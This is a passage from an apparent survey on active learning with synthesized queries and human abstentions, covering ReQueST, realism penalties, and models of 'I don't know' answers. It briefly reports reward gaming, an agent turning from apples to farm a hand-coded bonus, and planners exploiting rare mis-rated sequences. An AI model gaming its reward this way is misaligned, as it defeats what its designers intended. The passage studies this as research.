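Two recent experiments used generative models to make such images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, the researchers first showed people about 20,000 synthetic images and asked only whether each was a digit. They trained a network on the answers to predict which images people would accept, and used it to steer and filter a new batch. Other people then had to say which digit they saw in each new image. After the researchers dropped careless participants, 246 people and 19,943 images remained, with about six answers per image.

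For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two digits the researchers had aimed for. How often people were divided between the two depended on the pair. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 split people's answers, but fewer than 3% of those between 1 and 8 did, perhaps because few shapes could pass for either a 1 or an 8.

The networks' uncertainty predicted human disagreement poorly. For one network, the correlation between the two was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the network on people's answers. Further training on one person's answers improved predictions of that person by about five more percentage points. So some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, and a teacher may give the learner consistent answers even when other people would answer differently.

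Reznik and colleagues did something similar with photograph-like images. They took four networks with adversarial training, which many researchers had hoped would make networks classify more like people. They then searched for inputs to an image generator that would produce images two networks classified differently with high confidence, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people judged the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image. They had to choose one of the two labels, with no "neither" option, and mark the choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

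On images built to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks, so the finding is that the four networks scored about the same. People agreed well with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. If the four networks had been the hypotheses in a version space, these answers would have eliminated three and left one that contradicted people on about half of its disputed images.

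Another 17 networks, not used to make the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. People could answer most of these questions fairly consistently, and the networks' decision boundaries were in the wrong places.

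## Can a query be realistic and still separate the hypotheses?

The lions and race cars that people could recognise came from a search for disputed images among those that a generative model could produce. A learner that invents its own questions can do this systematically, by giving every possible query x a score:

score(x) = J(x) + λ log p(x)

J(x) measures how informative the answer would be, for example by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree about x. p(x) is the likelihood of x under a generative model of real data, so log p(x) is a large negative number when x looks unlike real data. The designer chooses λ ≥ 0, which sets how much informativeness the learner gives up for realism.

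Suppose two networks have learned to read digits, and the learner can ask about one of three images. The numbers here are made up, and the highest score in each column is in bold.

| Image | J | log p | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on which the networks disagree completely | 1.0 | −40 | **1.0** | 0.6 | −7.0 |
| A sloppy 7 on which they mostly disagree | 0.8 | −10 | 0.8 | **0.7** | −1.2 |
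| A neat 7 on which they agree | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.02 | **−0.4** |

Only the intermediate value of λ produces a useful query. At λ = 0, the query is unreadable noise. At λ = 0.2, it is a 7 that anyone can read, but the answer gives the learner no new information.

Many methods get some realism before λ has any effect. A variational autoencoder has one network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another that rebuilds the image from the list. The possible lists make up the *latent space*. Eight numbers can be enough to describe a small digit image roughly. If a learner changes the pixels directly, nearly every image it can produce is noise. If it changes the eight numbers instead, it can only produce images that the second network can draw, and that network has learned to draw digits. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, mention a method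 that uses such a model to generate inputs from regions where several classifiers disagree.

A latent space gives much less protection against images halfway between two digits. These models usually treat a point in that space as less likely the farther it is from zero. The midpoint between a 4 and a 9 is never farther from zero than both of them, so it can score well for realism and avoid a large penalty from λ even if no single label fits it.

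### Asking about things an agent might do

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this score for an agent that has to learn what its user wants. The method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), first uses recorded behaviour to learn a model of the environment that predicts what will follow each action. It uses this model to make up short sequences of events, and the user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction gives each step a reward. The finished agent plans its actions to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

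The researchers use the trolley problem to show why a learner would need to invent a query. A train is heading for some people, and the driver could divert it onto a track with other people. Suppose that in every training case, one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A driver who wants as few deaths as possible would then always do the same thing as a driver who thinks it wrong to steer a train into anyone. They differ only if the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty. This case is rare, so the learner has to invent it. People would easily understand the question, even if they found it hard to answer.

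Ideally, the learner would ask whatever question improves the finished agent most. It can't work this out, partly because it doesn't know where the agent will be used, so ReQueST uses four substitutes for J and makes up a separate sequence for each:

- It looks for sequences on which the networks disagree most. These are disambiguation queries in the strict sense.
- It looks for sequences with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can point out behaviour that scores well but isn't wanted.
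- It looks for sequences with the lowest predicted reward, because unsafe events are otherwise rare in the training data.
- It looks for sequences as different as possible from those the user has already labelled.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal without entering a trap. It started in the corner opposite the trap during training, but next to the trap in the final test. Methods that queried the user only about places the agent had visited never learned of the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could query any place on the map. Its first high-reward queries were in the far corner, because the only known good places were up and to the right of the start and it had extrapolated that places farther in that direction were even better. The user labelled that corner neutral. ReQueST eventually classified all the unsafe places correctly, and its agent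 never entered the trap.

Reddy and colleagues varied λ in three tasks. A middle value worked best for classifying digits, zero for the map, and full realism for a car-racing game. The map result is weak evidence, because they tried only zero and full realism there and had set up the task so that zero would win. Full realism confined the questions to places the agent could reach in one step from its starting corner. In the racing game, even high values of λ left the invented sequences incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start each one from a real recorded situation and further limit what could follow.

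The users in all these experiments were programs. For digits, the program was a classifier that gives a new image the label of the most similar images in a large labelled set, so it labels every smear. The test of λ could therefore show which questions helped the learner once they were answered, but not at what point people would stop understanding them. The best λ would probably be higher if people were answering.

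In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with people. Their agent had to collect apples in a simple 3D world, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring this world, and a network learned from the recordings to predict what the agent would see next. People then spent ten hours watching 700 short clips made by this network and drawing a curve under each to rate the agent from moment to moment. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, including the contractors' own, than training a standard agent, which fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on.

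So people can give useful answers about invented events, at least in a world this simple. But 500 of the clips showed random actions, and the other 200 showed what the learner rated very good or very bad. None targeted disagreement between hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge borderline cases.

The clips were also poor, with apples that flickered in and out of view and long sequences that sometimes became a jumble of colours. People were instructed to draw a zero both when the video was too blurry to tell what was happening and when there was no apple in view, so the learner couldn't tell which of the two a zero meant.

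### Marking the change on a row of images

Baum and Lang's volunteers had looked through a range of images for the boundary of a digit class. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, used a similar method with a much better source of images. Their learner picks the image it classifies with the least certainty and draws a line through it in latent space, at right angles to its current decision boundary. A generative model turns points along the line into a row of images, in which a 0 might gradually become an 8. The person marks where the change happens, and the learner fits its boundary to these marks as well as to ordinary labels.

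Ten people each judged ten rows from each of three datasets. They could also report that they saw no change.

| Dataset | Rows without a visible change | Average distance from the mean mark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 2 of 10 | 4 images |
| 0s and 8s on house numbers | 1 of 10 | 1 image |
| Shoes and handbags | 5 of 10 | 9 images |

To find out how much such differences matter, the researchers had a classifier mark the rows and added random errors to its marks. Without errors, marking rows gave an average accuracy of 97.3% over 150 questions on handwritten digits, compared with 96.1% for labelling single images. The advantage shrank as the errors grew. It was gone at a typical error of four images for handwritten digits and house numbers, and at five for shoes and handbags. The differences between people's marks were well below the error at which the advantage was gone for house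 numbers, right at it for handwritten digits, and far above it for shoes and handbags.

When a person marked the rows, ten questions gave an average accuracy of 88% on handwritten digits, compared with 85% for labelling single images. On the other two datasets, the difference was one percentage point and could have been due to chance. The comparison favours the rows a little, because the learner got the selected image's label as well as the mark, and because looking through a row counted as one question however long it took.

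Still, this is better than the 1992 result, when the clicks did worse than asking nothing. The generator and the use of ordinary labels alongside the marks are probably part of the reason. Huijser and van Gemert noticed that people struggle to place a single mark when many neighbouring images look alike. They suggest asking them to mark both ends of the uncertain stretch, which would also have suited Baum and Lang's volunteers. They doubt that the method would work well for text or speech, where people can't take in a whole row at a glance.

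### Starting from a real example

A learner can also do without a generative model if it makes only small changes to real data. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) gives the example of a program that learns to diagnose a disease from patient records. If the program makes up a whole record, the result may be gibberish to a doctor. If it changes a few entries in a real record, a doctor can probably make sense of the result, and the answer shows whether those entries matter to the diagnosis. A query is *r-local* if it differs from some real example in at most r entries.

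Changing even one position in an example can help a lot. Suppose that the label of a string of ones and zeros again depends on whether the number of ones is odd, but that only certain unknown positions count. Nobody knows an efficient way to find these positions from random examples if some of the labels are wrong. With 1-local queries it is easy. The learner flips one position and sees whether the label changes. If it does, that position counts. To guard against wrong labels, the learner repeats the test on several examples and takes the majority result. Unlike Baum and Lang's learner, it never has to ask about a half.

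Awasthi and colleagues proved that some richer kinds of rule, such as decision trees, are also learnable if the number of permitted changes grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Ignoring constants, a thousand entries would require about ten changes. They also showed, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that every additional permitted change lets a learner learn something it couldn't learn before, so keeping queries close to real data limits what it can learn.

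Their results for richer rules assume that changing one entry makes an example rarer by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is two, ten changes can make a record about a thousand times rarer. Many real records don't meet this condition because their entries depend on each other. For example, changing one entry in a pregnant woman's record can produce a record of a pregnant man. A doctor could read that record easily but might have no idea what to diagnose.

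Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, applied the idea to sentences. Their program swaps a verb, noun or adjective for a word with a related meaning and the same grammatical role, and searches for the swaps that leave the classifier least certain. This can turn a film review that calls *Star Wars* boring into one that calls it fascinating. Several swaps in a row can produce unnatural wording. In "Da Vinci Code sucked, as expected," the last word became "forecasted" and then "preprogrammed."

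In the 2020 version of the paper, university students judged 95% of the altered sentences fully comprehensible, compared with 96% of the real ones and only 21% of those from a neural text generator. A classifier supplied the labels in the main experiments, but Zarecki and Markovitch also had people label 100 altered sentences for each of five datasets. The classifier's labels matched these people's labels almost as often as they matched the labels of real sentences. This is fairly good evidence that people can label such queries, although the study didn't compare how hard they found it.

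Schumann and Rehbein (2019) measured this in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1.2 million sentences from film reviews, chose points in its latent space that lay on their classifier's boundary between praise and criticism, and used the autoencoder to generate a sentence from each point. For comparison, they replaced each generated sentence with its *nearest real neighbour*, the sentence in the collection closest to the chosen point in latent space. One of the researchers labelled 500 sentences per method in each of three runs without knowing which method each came from, and skipped any that were neutral or made no sense.

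| Source of the sentences | Median time per sentence | Skipped | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the network (two variants) | 1.4 and 1.9 s | 28% and 21% | 4 and 5 words |
| Nearest real neighbour (two variants) | 4.1 s | 34% and 36% | 9 and 10 words |
| Real, classifier least confident | 4.2 s | 39% | 10 words |
| Real, picked at random | 4.1 s | 37% | 9 words |

The invented sentences were easier to label than real ones, partly because they were half as long and partly because many sentences in real reviews express no opinion. But some were surprisingly easy, given that the classifier was uncertain how to label them. "Absolutely terrible!" is a typical example. The classifier had started with only the phrases "good movie" and "bad movie", so it was uncertain about many sentences whose meaning is obvious to people.

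The network also loses something when it puts a point into words. When Schumann and Rehbein fed the sentences back into the autoencoder, the resulting points were some distance from the ones the learner had chosen, so the person was answering a slightly different question from the one the learner had selected. The sentences were still more useful than ones written from random points. About half of the labelled sentences already existed word for word in the collection of real sentences.

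The classifier improved most per label with nearest real neighbours, and most per minute of the annotator's time with invented sentences. The advantage of a real neighbour is that somebody wrote it. However, the closest real example may be far from the ideal query, and the hypotheses may predict the same label for it even though they predict different labels for the query it replaces.

### Rules that differ only on unrealistic inputs

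None of this helps if the hypotheses agree on every realistic input. If p(x) is zero wherever they disagree, log p(x) is minus infinity there, and any λ above zero rules out every query that could separate them. Even if they disagree on one real input in a million, a pool of 10,000 examples has only about a 1% chance of containing one that would help.

One reply is that such a difference doesn't matter. Learning theory usually defines a rule's error as the chance that it mislabels an input drawn from the same source as the training data. Awasthi and colleagues use this definition even though their learner may ask about inputs that this source would hardly ever produce. Two rules that agree on everything the source produces have the same error, so a question that separates them is wasted. The results of Reddy and colleagues support this reply when the test conditions match those the system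 learned in. In those tests, both for digits and on the map, methods that asked only about real data did as well as ReQueST or better.

The map also shows what is wrong with this reply. After the agent's starting point was moved to the other corner, the agent had to deal first with a place it had hardly ever visited. Two rules that differed only at that place had the same error before the move, but afterwards one of them sent the agent into the trap.

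An agent can also bring about the unusual cases itself. Rahtz and colleagues wanted to give their agent a bonus for each apple it ate. They programmed the bonus to apply when the predicted reward rose to a high value and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent reaches an apple and the apple disappears. This is the same as rewarding the agent for eating, as long as it eats the apples it walks up to. But the agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple went out of view, collected the bonus, turned back and did it again. The researchers wrote this rule by hand, but a learned rule could go wrong in the same way.

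A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Their agent simulates 128 random sequences of actions, follows the one with the highest predicted reward for 50 steps, and then plans again. In a full episode of 900 steps, it considers 2,304 sequences. Suppose a mistaken rule is wrong about one sequence in a thousand and gives those sequences the highest reward. Someone checking random sequences would find the rule 99.9% accurate, but the agent would have a 90% chance of considering at least one bad sequence in an episode, and it would follow a bad sequence whenever it considered one.

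Whether the difference matters therefore depends on what the system will do. The designers of an envelope sorter can ignore noise as long as the envelopes stay the same. If a system acts on what it has learned, and especially if it searches for whatever its rule rates highest, its designers can't assume its inputs will stay realistic.

But an unrealistic query can still be easy to understand. The trolley case is very unlikely but perfectly clear, and a point in the far corner of a map is as easy to read as any other. Noise is both unlikely and meaningless. Because p(x) measures how common something is in the training data, λ penalises all three for being rare, although people have trouble only with the noise. Penalising queries that people can't read would make more sense. The 2025 study that produced the doubtful digits came close to this with its network for predicting which images people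 would accept.

For a sequence of events, ReQueST calculates p as the likelihood of the starting situation multiplied by the likelihood of each step that follows. A designer could also drop the penalty for an unlikely starting situation and keep the one for unlikely steps. The learner could then put five people on one track and one on the other, but the train would still have to move realistically.

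A realistic query can sometimes replace an unrealistic one. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording of a contractor falling off the edge, trained a new simulator on the rest and collected new ratings. The agent was about as safe as before. The raters had been told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so the learner could find out that the edge was bad without showing them a fall.

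This works only if there is something like an edge to approach. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the grippers open. They suggest either practising with plastic cups and hoping the lesson carries over, or relying on the robot to stick to what it has seen go well, which is keeping its grippers closed. The second idea wouldn't have been enough in another version of their own world, where the agent had to avoid touching certain red blocks. The blocks were on the way to the apples, so the agent needed to know they were bad.

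## What can a learner do with "I don't know"?

People will answer some questions with "I don't know", however carefully the learner chooses them. (Here the person abstains, unlike in the KWIK game, where the learner could abstain by outputting "ambiguous".) The learner could ignore these answers, but then it may keep asking about cases the person can't decide. To do better, it has to assume something about when people abstain.

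### Two unanswered questions about a tank

Suppose a learner has to work out what an army means by "tank". Each vehicle is described by whether it has tracks, a gun and camouflage paint. The learner has been told that the army's rule is a list of required features, so adding a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no". The person answering its questions has already said that a painted vehicle with tracks and a gun is a tank.

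The learner asks about the same vehicle without paint. The person says "yes", so paint isn't required. The learner then removes the tracks, and the person says "no", so tracks are required. When it removes the gun instead, the person says "I don't know". The learner tries the painted version of this gunless vehicle and gets "I don't know" again.

| The vehicle has... | Rule: tracks | Rule: tracks and a gun | The person's answer |
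|---|---|---|---|
| tracks, a gun and paint | yes | yes | yes |
| tracks and a gun | yes | yes | yes |
| tracks and paint | yes | no | I don't know |
| tracks only | yes | no | I don't know |
| no tracks | no | no | no |

Only two rules still fit, and they disagree only about the two vehicles the person abstained on. What the learner should do next depends on why the person abstained.

Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, assume that a coin flip decides, once for each possible input, whether the person can answer, so asking the same question again doesn't help. In their example, nobody can tell without more context whether "running" is a verb in "Tom is running back for his school football team".

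If abstentions are random, a person who says "I don't know" about one vehicle is no more likely to say it about a similar one, so the learner can try another question that settles the same point. In the example it had only two such questions, and a person who abstains half the time would leave both unanswered one time in four. With ten irrelevant features instead of one, the learner could ask about any of 1,024 vehicles to find out whether a gun is required. Even someone who abstained 99% of the time would leave all of those questions unanswered only about once in 30,000 times.

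Angluin and Slonim also let the learner submit a whole rule, and they assume that the reply is always right. Here the learner could propose "tracks" and get either approval or a counterexample, such as a vehicle with tracks and no gun that isn't a tank. It is strange to assume that someone who has just failed to classify that vehicle could supply it as a counterexample. Angluin and Slonim defend the assumption with the case of a learner that predicts a series of events and gets its counterexamples from what actually happens, but observing events wouldn't show a learner what an army means by "tank".

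**An adversary.** Angluin and colleagues let an adversary place the abstentions wherever they do the most damage, up to a limit L on the number of unanswered inputs plus their total length. They call a question asked under these conditions a *limited membership query*. The learner only has to find a *nonstrictly* correct rule, meaning one that is right about every input except possibly those on which the person abstained. In the example, either of the two remaining rules would be acceptable.

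Their reason is that if a person can't classify a blur between a 5 and a 7, it doesn't matter how the learner classifies it. This is reasonable for digits, but less convincing for vehicles if the army will shoot at whatever the program labels a tank. It also wouldn't suit the value learner that Soares imagined, whose programmers might well answer "I don't know" about the mechanical dolls. A nonstrictly correct rule could then count the dolls as happy people, and a system that acted on the rule might make many of them.

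In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner must find out which cases the person can't decide. The person may say "I don't know" any number of times, but not about a case that their other answers settle. If the person had said "no" to the vehicle with only tracks, it would follow that a gun is required, so they would have to say "no" to the painted one too.

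A teacher of this kind behaves like someone who has several rules in mind and answers yes or no only when they all agree. In the tank example, the rules are "tracks" and "tracks and a gun". The learner has to reproduce all three answers: yes for a vehicle with tracks and a gun, no for one without tracks, and "I don't know" for one with tracks but no gun.

So the person has something like a version space too. The learner can narrow its own set of rules down to the person's set, but no further, because the person will answer "I don't know" to any question that would split the remaining rules. A learner that always looks for an even split will seek out these questions. After a run of "I don't know" answers, it may do better to record the area as undecided and stop asking. A cautious system could then leave undecided cases alone, which it can't do if it was forced to pick one of the two rules.

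The consistency requirement is hard for people to meet, though, because they would have to notice everything that follows from their earlier answers. Someone can easily say "no" to a bare tracked vehicle and then hesitate over a painted one.

### What can be learned in reasonable time

The theory concerns what a learner can find in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the size of the rule. Much of it is about *monotone DNF* rules, which list alternative combinations of features, such as "tracks and a gun, or wings and bombs".

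| Who decides where the person abstains | What the learner must get right | What it can learn in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (Angluin and Slonim) | Every input | Monotone DNF, at any fixed rate of abstention below 100%, if it can also submit whole rules |
| An adversary with a limit (Angluin and colleagues) | Every input that got an answer | Single combinations of features, or a fixed number of alternatives; any monotone DNF if it can also submit whole rules |
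| The teacher's own consistency (Frazier and colleagues) | "Yes", "no" and "I don't know" | Teachers with a fixed number of monotone DNF rules, or of decision trees, in mind |

Angluin and Slonim's learner starts from a known positive example and looks for a smaller one by removing up to d features at a time. When it can't get another "yes", it guesses that every example on which the person abstained is positive and adds them all to its rule. Later counterexamples remove the wrong guesses. If people abstain half the time, d can be 1, and the number of questions grows with the square of the number of features. At 90%, their formula gives d = 4, and the number of guesses can grow with the fifth power. Bshouty and Eiron's method, in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries* (2002), needs fewer questions, on the order of (tn/(1 − p))² for t alternatives,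 n features and an abstention rate p. Raising the abstention rate from 0 to 90% multiplies this by 100, but it still grows with the square of n. Goldman and Mathais, in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, extended the random model to rules that may also require a feature to be absent, as long as the number of alternatives is fixed.

These results depend heavily on the abstentions being random. The learner can cope with 90% of answers missing at random, but Angluin and Slonim describe an adversary who can defeat it by withholding only 25%. This adversary refuses to answer whenever an input has both of the first two features. If every alternative in the rule requires both features, the adversary withholds every "yes". Membership queries then don't help the learner, and it needs exponential time.

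The limit L keeps the adversary from doing this. With 20 features and five abstentions, Angluin and colleagues' learner finds a single combination of features in at most 121 questions, although there are about a million possible inputs. They also proved that abstentions can force the learner to ask many more questions. Suppose the rule requires a particular 17 of the 20 features, and the person abstains on all 211 inputs that lack two features or fewer. Exactly one of the 1,140 inputs that lack three features is a "yes", and the learner may have to ask about 1,139 of them to find it, much as with Dasgupta's points on a circle.

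Consistently ignorant teachers have no such limit. They can answer "I don't know" to a large share of all inputs, as long as a few rules are enough to describe which ones. But gaps in the teacher's knowledge can still make learning harder. Frazier and colleagues showed that such gaps make learning sets of simple if-then rules (*Horn clauses*) as hard as learning DNF rules in general.

### Using abstentions to find the border

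Angluin and Slonim conceded that uniformly random abstention is unrealistic. A teacher might well be less certain near the border of a concept, but they thought a model of this would be hard to analyse. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) analysed such a model in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* and found that a learner can use the abstentions to locate the border.

In their simplest case the learner is again looking for a threshold between 0 and 1. They assume that people abstain at least as often close to the threshold as they do farther away. The learner then works as follows:

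1. It asks repeatedly about the points a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way along the line.
2. If it gets clearly more answers at the three-quarter point than at the midpoint, the threshold can't be in the top quarter, because the three-quarter point would then be closer to it than the midpoint. The learner discards the top quarter. It applies the same test to the bottom quarter.
3. It also discards a quarter if the labels themselves clearly show that the threshold is elsewhere.
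4. It repeats all this on the part that remains.

Suppose the threshold is at 0.3 and the chance of getting an answer is the square root of the distance from it. The person then answers 22% of the time at 0.25, 45% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.75. After enough questions, the learner can discard everything above 0.75 from these answer rates alone, so the method would work even if the labels were random.

Yan and colleagues also compared abstentions with mistakes. Suppose someone never mislabels anything but abstains with probability 1 − Δ at distance Δ from the threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs about 100 questions to locate the threshold to within 0.01. If we remove the "I don't know" button and the person tosses a coin whenever they would have abstained, they are wrong with probability (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner needs about 10,000 questions. Forcing people to choose a label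 can therefore greatly increase the number of questions a learner has to ask.

If the person abstains at the same rate all around the threshold, say 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, abstentions don't help within that range. The method also needs an independent reply each time it repeats a question, but a real person would remember the last one, so the learner would probably have to ask many people. And the number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because the method runs a separate search along each line of a grid. For a digit image described by eight numbers and a fairly smooth boundary, an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of ten million searches.

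### Learning when a person will abstain

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, consider a learner that can ask about each item only once and has a fixed budget of questions. It learns two things together, the rule and the chance that the person will abstain on a given item. One of their two methods picks the item with the highest value of

1 − r² − (1 − r)² Σ p(y)²

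where r is the estimated chance of an abstention and p(y) is the predicted probability of label y. This is the chance that two independent guesses at the person's reply would differ, counting "I don't know" as a possible reply. If two labels are equally likely, an item that the person is sure to label scores 0.5 and one that the person is sure to skip scores 0. But the maximum, 0.67, is at r = 1/3. The learner prefers an item that the person might skip to one that the person will certainly label, because it also gets credit for finding out when the person skips. That is a questionable use of the budget if only the rule matters.

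Nguyen and colleagues tested their methods on posts from internet discussion groups, with a program deciding when to abstain. When the program abstained on posts unrelated to the task, the methods beat ordinary active learning once such posts made up more than 40% of the total. When it abstained on the hardest posts, the methods had an advantage only if it skipped between 20% and 40%. With a good initial estimate of the abstention rates, the learner did very well in this second case too. The approach is therefore good at avoiding irrelevant questions, but near the border, where disambiguation queries usually fall, it needs to know the person's abstention habits in advance.

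People can also make up their minds. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, describe someone who is labelling web pages as being about basketball or not. The work is easy until a page about basketball jerseys comes up. The person skips it and a few more like it, then suddenly decides how to treat all pages about basketball clothing and has no trouble with them afterwards. Earlier experiments had found this in people who were sorting pages about cooking, gardening and travel. (Whether the person has then discovered what they meant or has just decided it is a separate question.)

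In the model, each new question about an undecided topic has a probability β of triggering such an epiphany, so it takes 1/β questions on average. The learner asks about items on which its remaining rules disagree, and an abstention removes none of the rules. Huang and colleagues proved that, with a single undecided topic, waiting for the epiphany adds at most (3/β) ln(4/δ) questions, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If β and δ are both 0.05, the average wait is 20 questions and the bound is about 263. They add a second term for the questions the learner asks meanwhile about topics the person does understand.

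This is a worst case. In simulations, the number of extra questions depended on where the person was undecided. With a threshold at 0.5 and an undecided region from 0.4 to 0.6, it grew almost in proportion to 1/β. With an undecided region from 0.7 to 0.9, β made no difference, because the learner soon had no reason to ask about that region. The same thing happened when the task was to tell handwritten 5s from other digits. If the simulated person was undecided about 3s, which look quite like 5s, and β was small, choosing the questions was no better than asking at random. If the person was undecided about 1s, choosing the questions was always much better.

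The epiphany model therefore supports the opposite advice from the consistently ignorant teacher model. After several abstentions in one area, the learner should ask about more cases of the same kind, at least if its rules still disagree there. Huang and colleagues suggest that the learner could ask fewer questions by showing the person a screenful of similar items without asking for labels. They also admit that people may go back on an epiphany, which their model doesn't allow.

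### Abstention as evidence for a rule

Nguyen and colleagues' learner treats a person's abstentions as unrelated to the rule they have in mind, so an "I don't know" changes only its estimate of when the person abstains. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) drops this assumption. If people abstain near the border of the concept they have in mind, an "I don't know" is a clue to where that border is.

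Take the tank photographs again, and suppose that the learner thinks "tank" and "sunshine" equally likely. It shows the person an empty field under thin cloud. Someone who means "tank" will find this easy and abstain perhaps 10% of the time. Someone who means "sunshine" has to decide whether thin cloud counts, and may abstain 60% of the time. If the person does abstain, Bayes' rule gives

P(sunshine | abstains) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

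The "I don't know" has raised the probability of "sunshine" from 50% to 86% without giving the learner a label. If the person had answered, that alone would have lowered the probability to 0.20 / 0.65, or 31%, before the learner looked at the label.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan work out how much a question is worth when both kinds of evidence count. For a rule with a single unknown parameter, their formula reduces to

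information = r J + r(1 − r) q²

Here r is the chance of getting an answer (in the last formula it was the chance of an abstention), J is the information in the label, and q measures how strongly the person's willingness to answer depends on the parameter. The first term is the value of the label multiplied by the chance of getting one. The second is the value of seeing whether the person answers, which is zero if the person is certain to answer or if their willingness to answer does not depend on the parameter.

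The second term shrinks further if the learner doesn't know the person's habits. Suppose people skip both borderline pictures and dark ones, and the learner doesn't know how much darkness puts this person off. If the borderline pictures are also the dark ones, the learner can't tell why the person skipped them. The second term therefore includes only the part of the pattern that such habits couldn't explain, and sometimes there is no such part.

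The benefits so far are modest. In simulations, the gains from counting abstentions as evidence were small and depended on how the simulated person abstained and on the number of questions. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also replayed a set of consumer complaints that real workers had labelled or skipped, and gave the learner the correct label whenever a worker had answered. With the two largest budgets, their method made fewer errors than one that only multiplied the value of each question by the chance of an answer. With the smallest budget, asking wherever the learner is least certain did better. The replay compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the abstentions.

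### When the inference misleads

The increase from 50% to 86% is only as reliable as the figures of 60% and 10%, which assume that the person abstains because the case is borderline.

People also get tired. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person is tired and skips everything. A single abstention then has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the person means "sunshine" and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if the person means "tank". It raises the probability of "sunshine" to 59%, compared with 86% if tiredness is ignored. If the person skips five such pictures in a row, a learner that ignores tiredness and treats them as five separate clues will give "sunshine" a probability of 99.99%. The correct figure is 52%, lower than after one abstention, because even someone who meant "sunshine" would rarely skip all five unless they were tired.

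An unreadable picture causes a similar mistake. If a photograph is so blurred that 90% of people would skip it whatever they meant by their labels, an abstention should leave the learner at 50%. A learner that doesn't account for the blur will move to 86%. The risk is greatest for invented queries, because they are often illegible.

Yan and colleagues write that abstentions, unlike wrong labels, never mislead their algorithm. This is true only if people abstain most near the threshold. If the threshold is at 0.1 and the images around the middle of the line are unreadable, the learner may get more answers at 0.25 than at 0.5. It would then discard everything below 0.25, including the threshold.

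Labels can also be missing for the clearest cases. Nguyen and colleagues mention lung cancer screening, which doctors recommend only for people at high risk, such as heavy smokers between 55 and 74. There is often no record of whether people at low risk have cancer. A learner that treated missing labels as a sign of doubt would put the boundary between cancer and no cancer among the people least likely to have it.

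A learner can guard against some of this by asking why the person abstained. "I can't make it out" is a reason to improve the picture, and "it could go either way" is evidence about the border. The learner can also easily check for tiredness by including an obvious case now and then, such as a clear photograph of a tank in bright sunshine. Someone who skips it is probably tired and needs a break.

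## What if people answer anyway and are wrong?

A tired person may also keep answering and start making mistakes. An "I don't know" shows that a label is missing, but a wrong label looks just like a right one. The harm depends partly on whether the person would make the same mistake again.

### Slips and lasting mistakes

If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the learner can repeat the question and go with the majority. Even with someone who is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 39 answers is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Angluin and colleagues think this approach is sensible when something like a bad phone line garbles the answers at random.

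People often repeat the same mistake when asked the same question again. *Active Diagnosis under Unknown Persistent Noise* gives the example of a victim who has misidentified a symptom and is unlikely to change the answer when asked again. If the chance of such an error is 10%, hearing the same answer five times leaves the odds that it is right at 9 to 1. A learner that treats the five answers as independent will calculate odds of 59,049 to 1.

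Persistent errors are harder to handle than independent ones. A learner that can handle persistent errors can also handle independent ones by reusing the first answer it gets to each question instead of asking again. If errors are independent, the learner can also repeat a question, and two different answers reveal a mistake.

When repetition doesn't help, the learner can ask several related questions. In the tank example with ten irrelevant features, any of 1,024 different vehicles could be used to test whether a gun is required. If the person makes persistent mistakes about a random 30% of them, the learner can ask about 39 and again take the majority answer. Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, in *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise*, extend this kind of statistical method to membership queries with persistent errors. Their method also requires the errors on different inputs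 to be independent. But if the person has misunderstood the army's rule and thinks that guns don't matter, all 1,024 answers will be wrong in the same way.

### When an adversary chooses the mistakes

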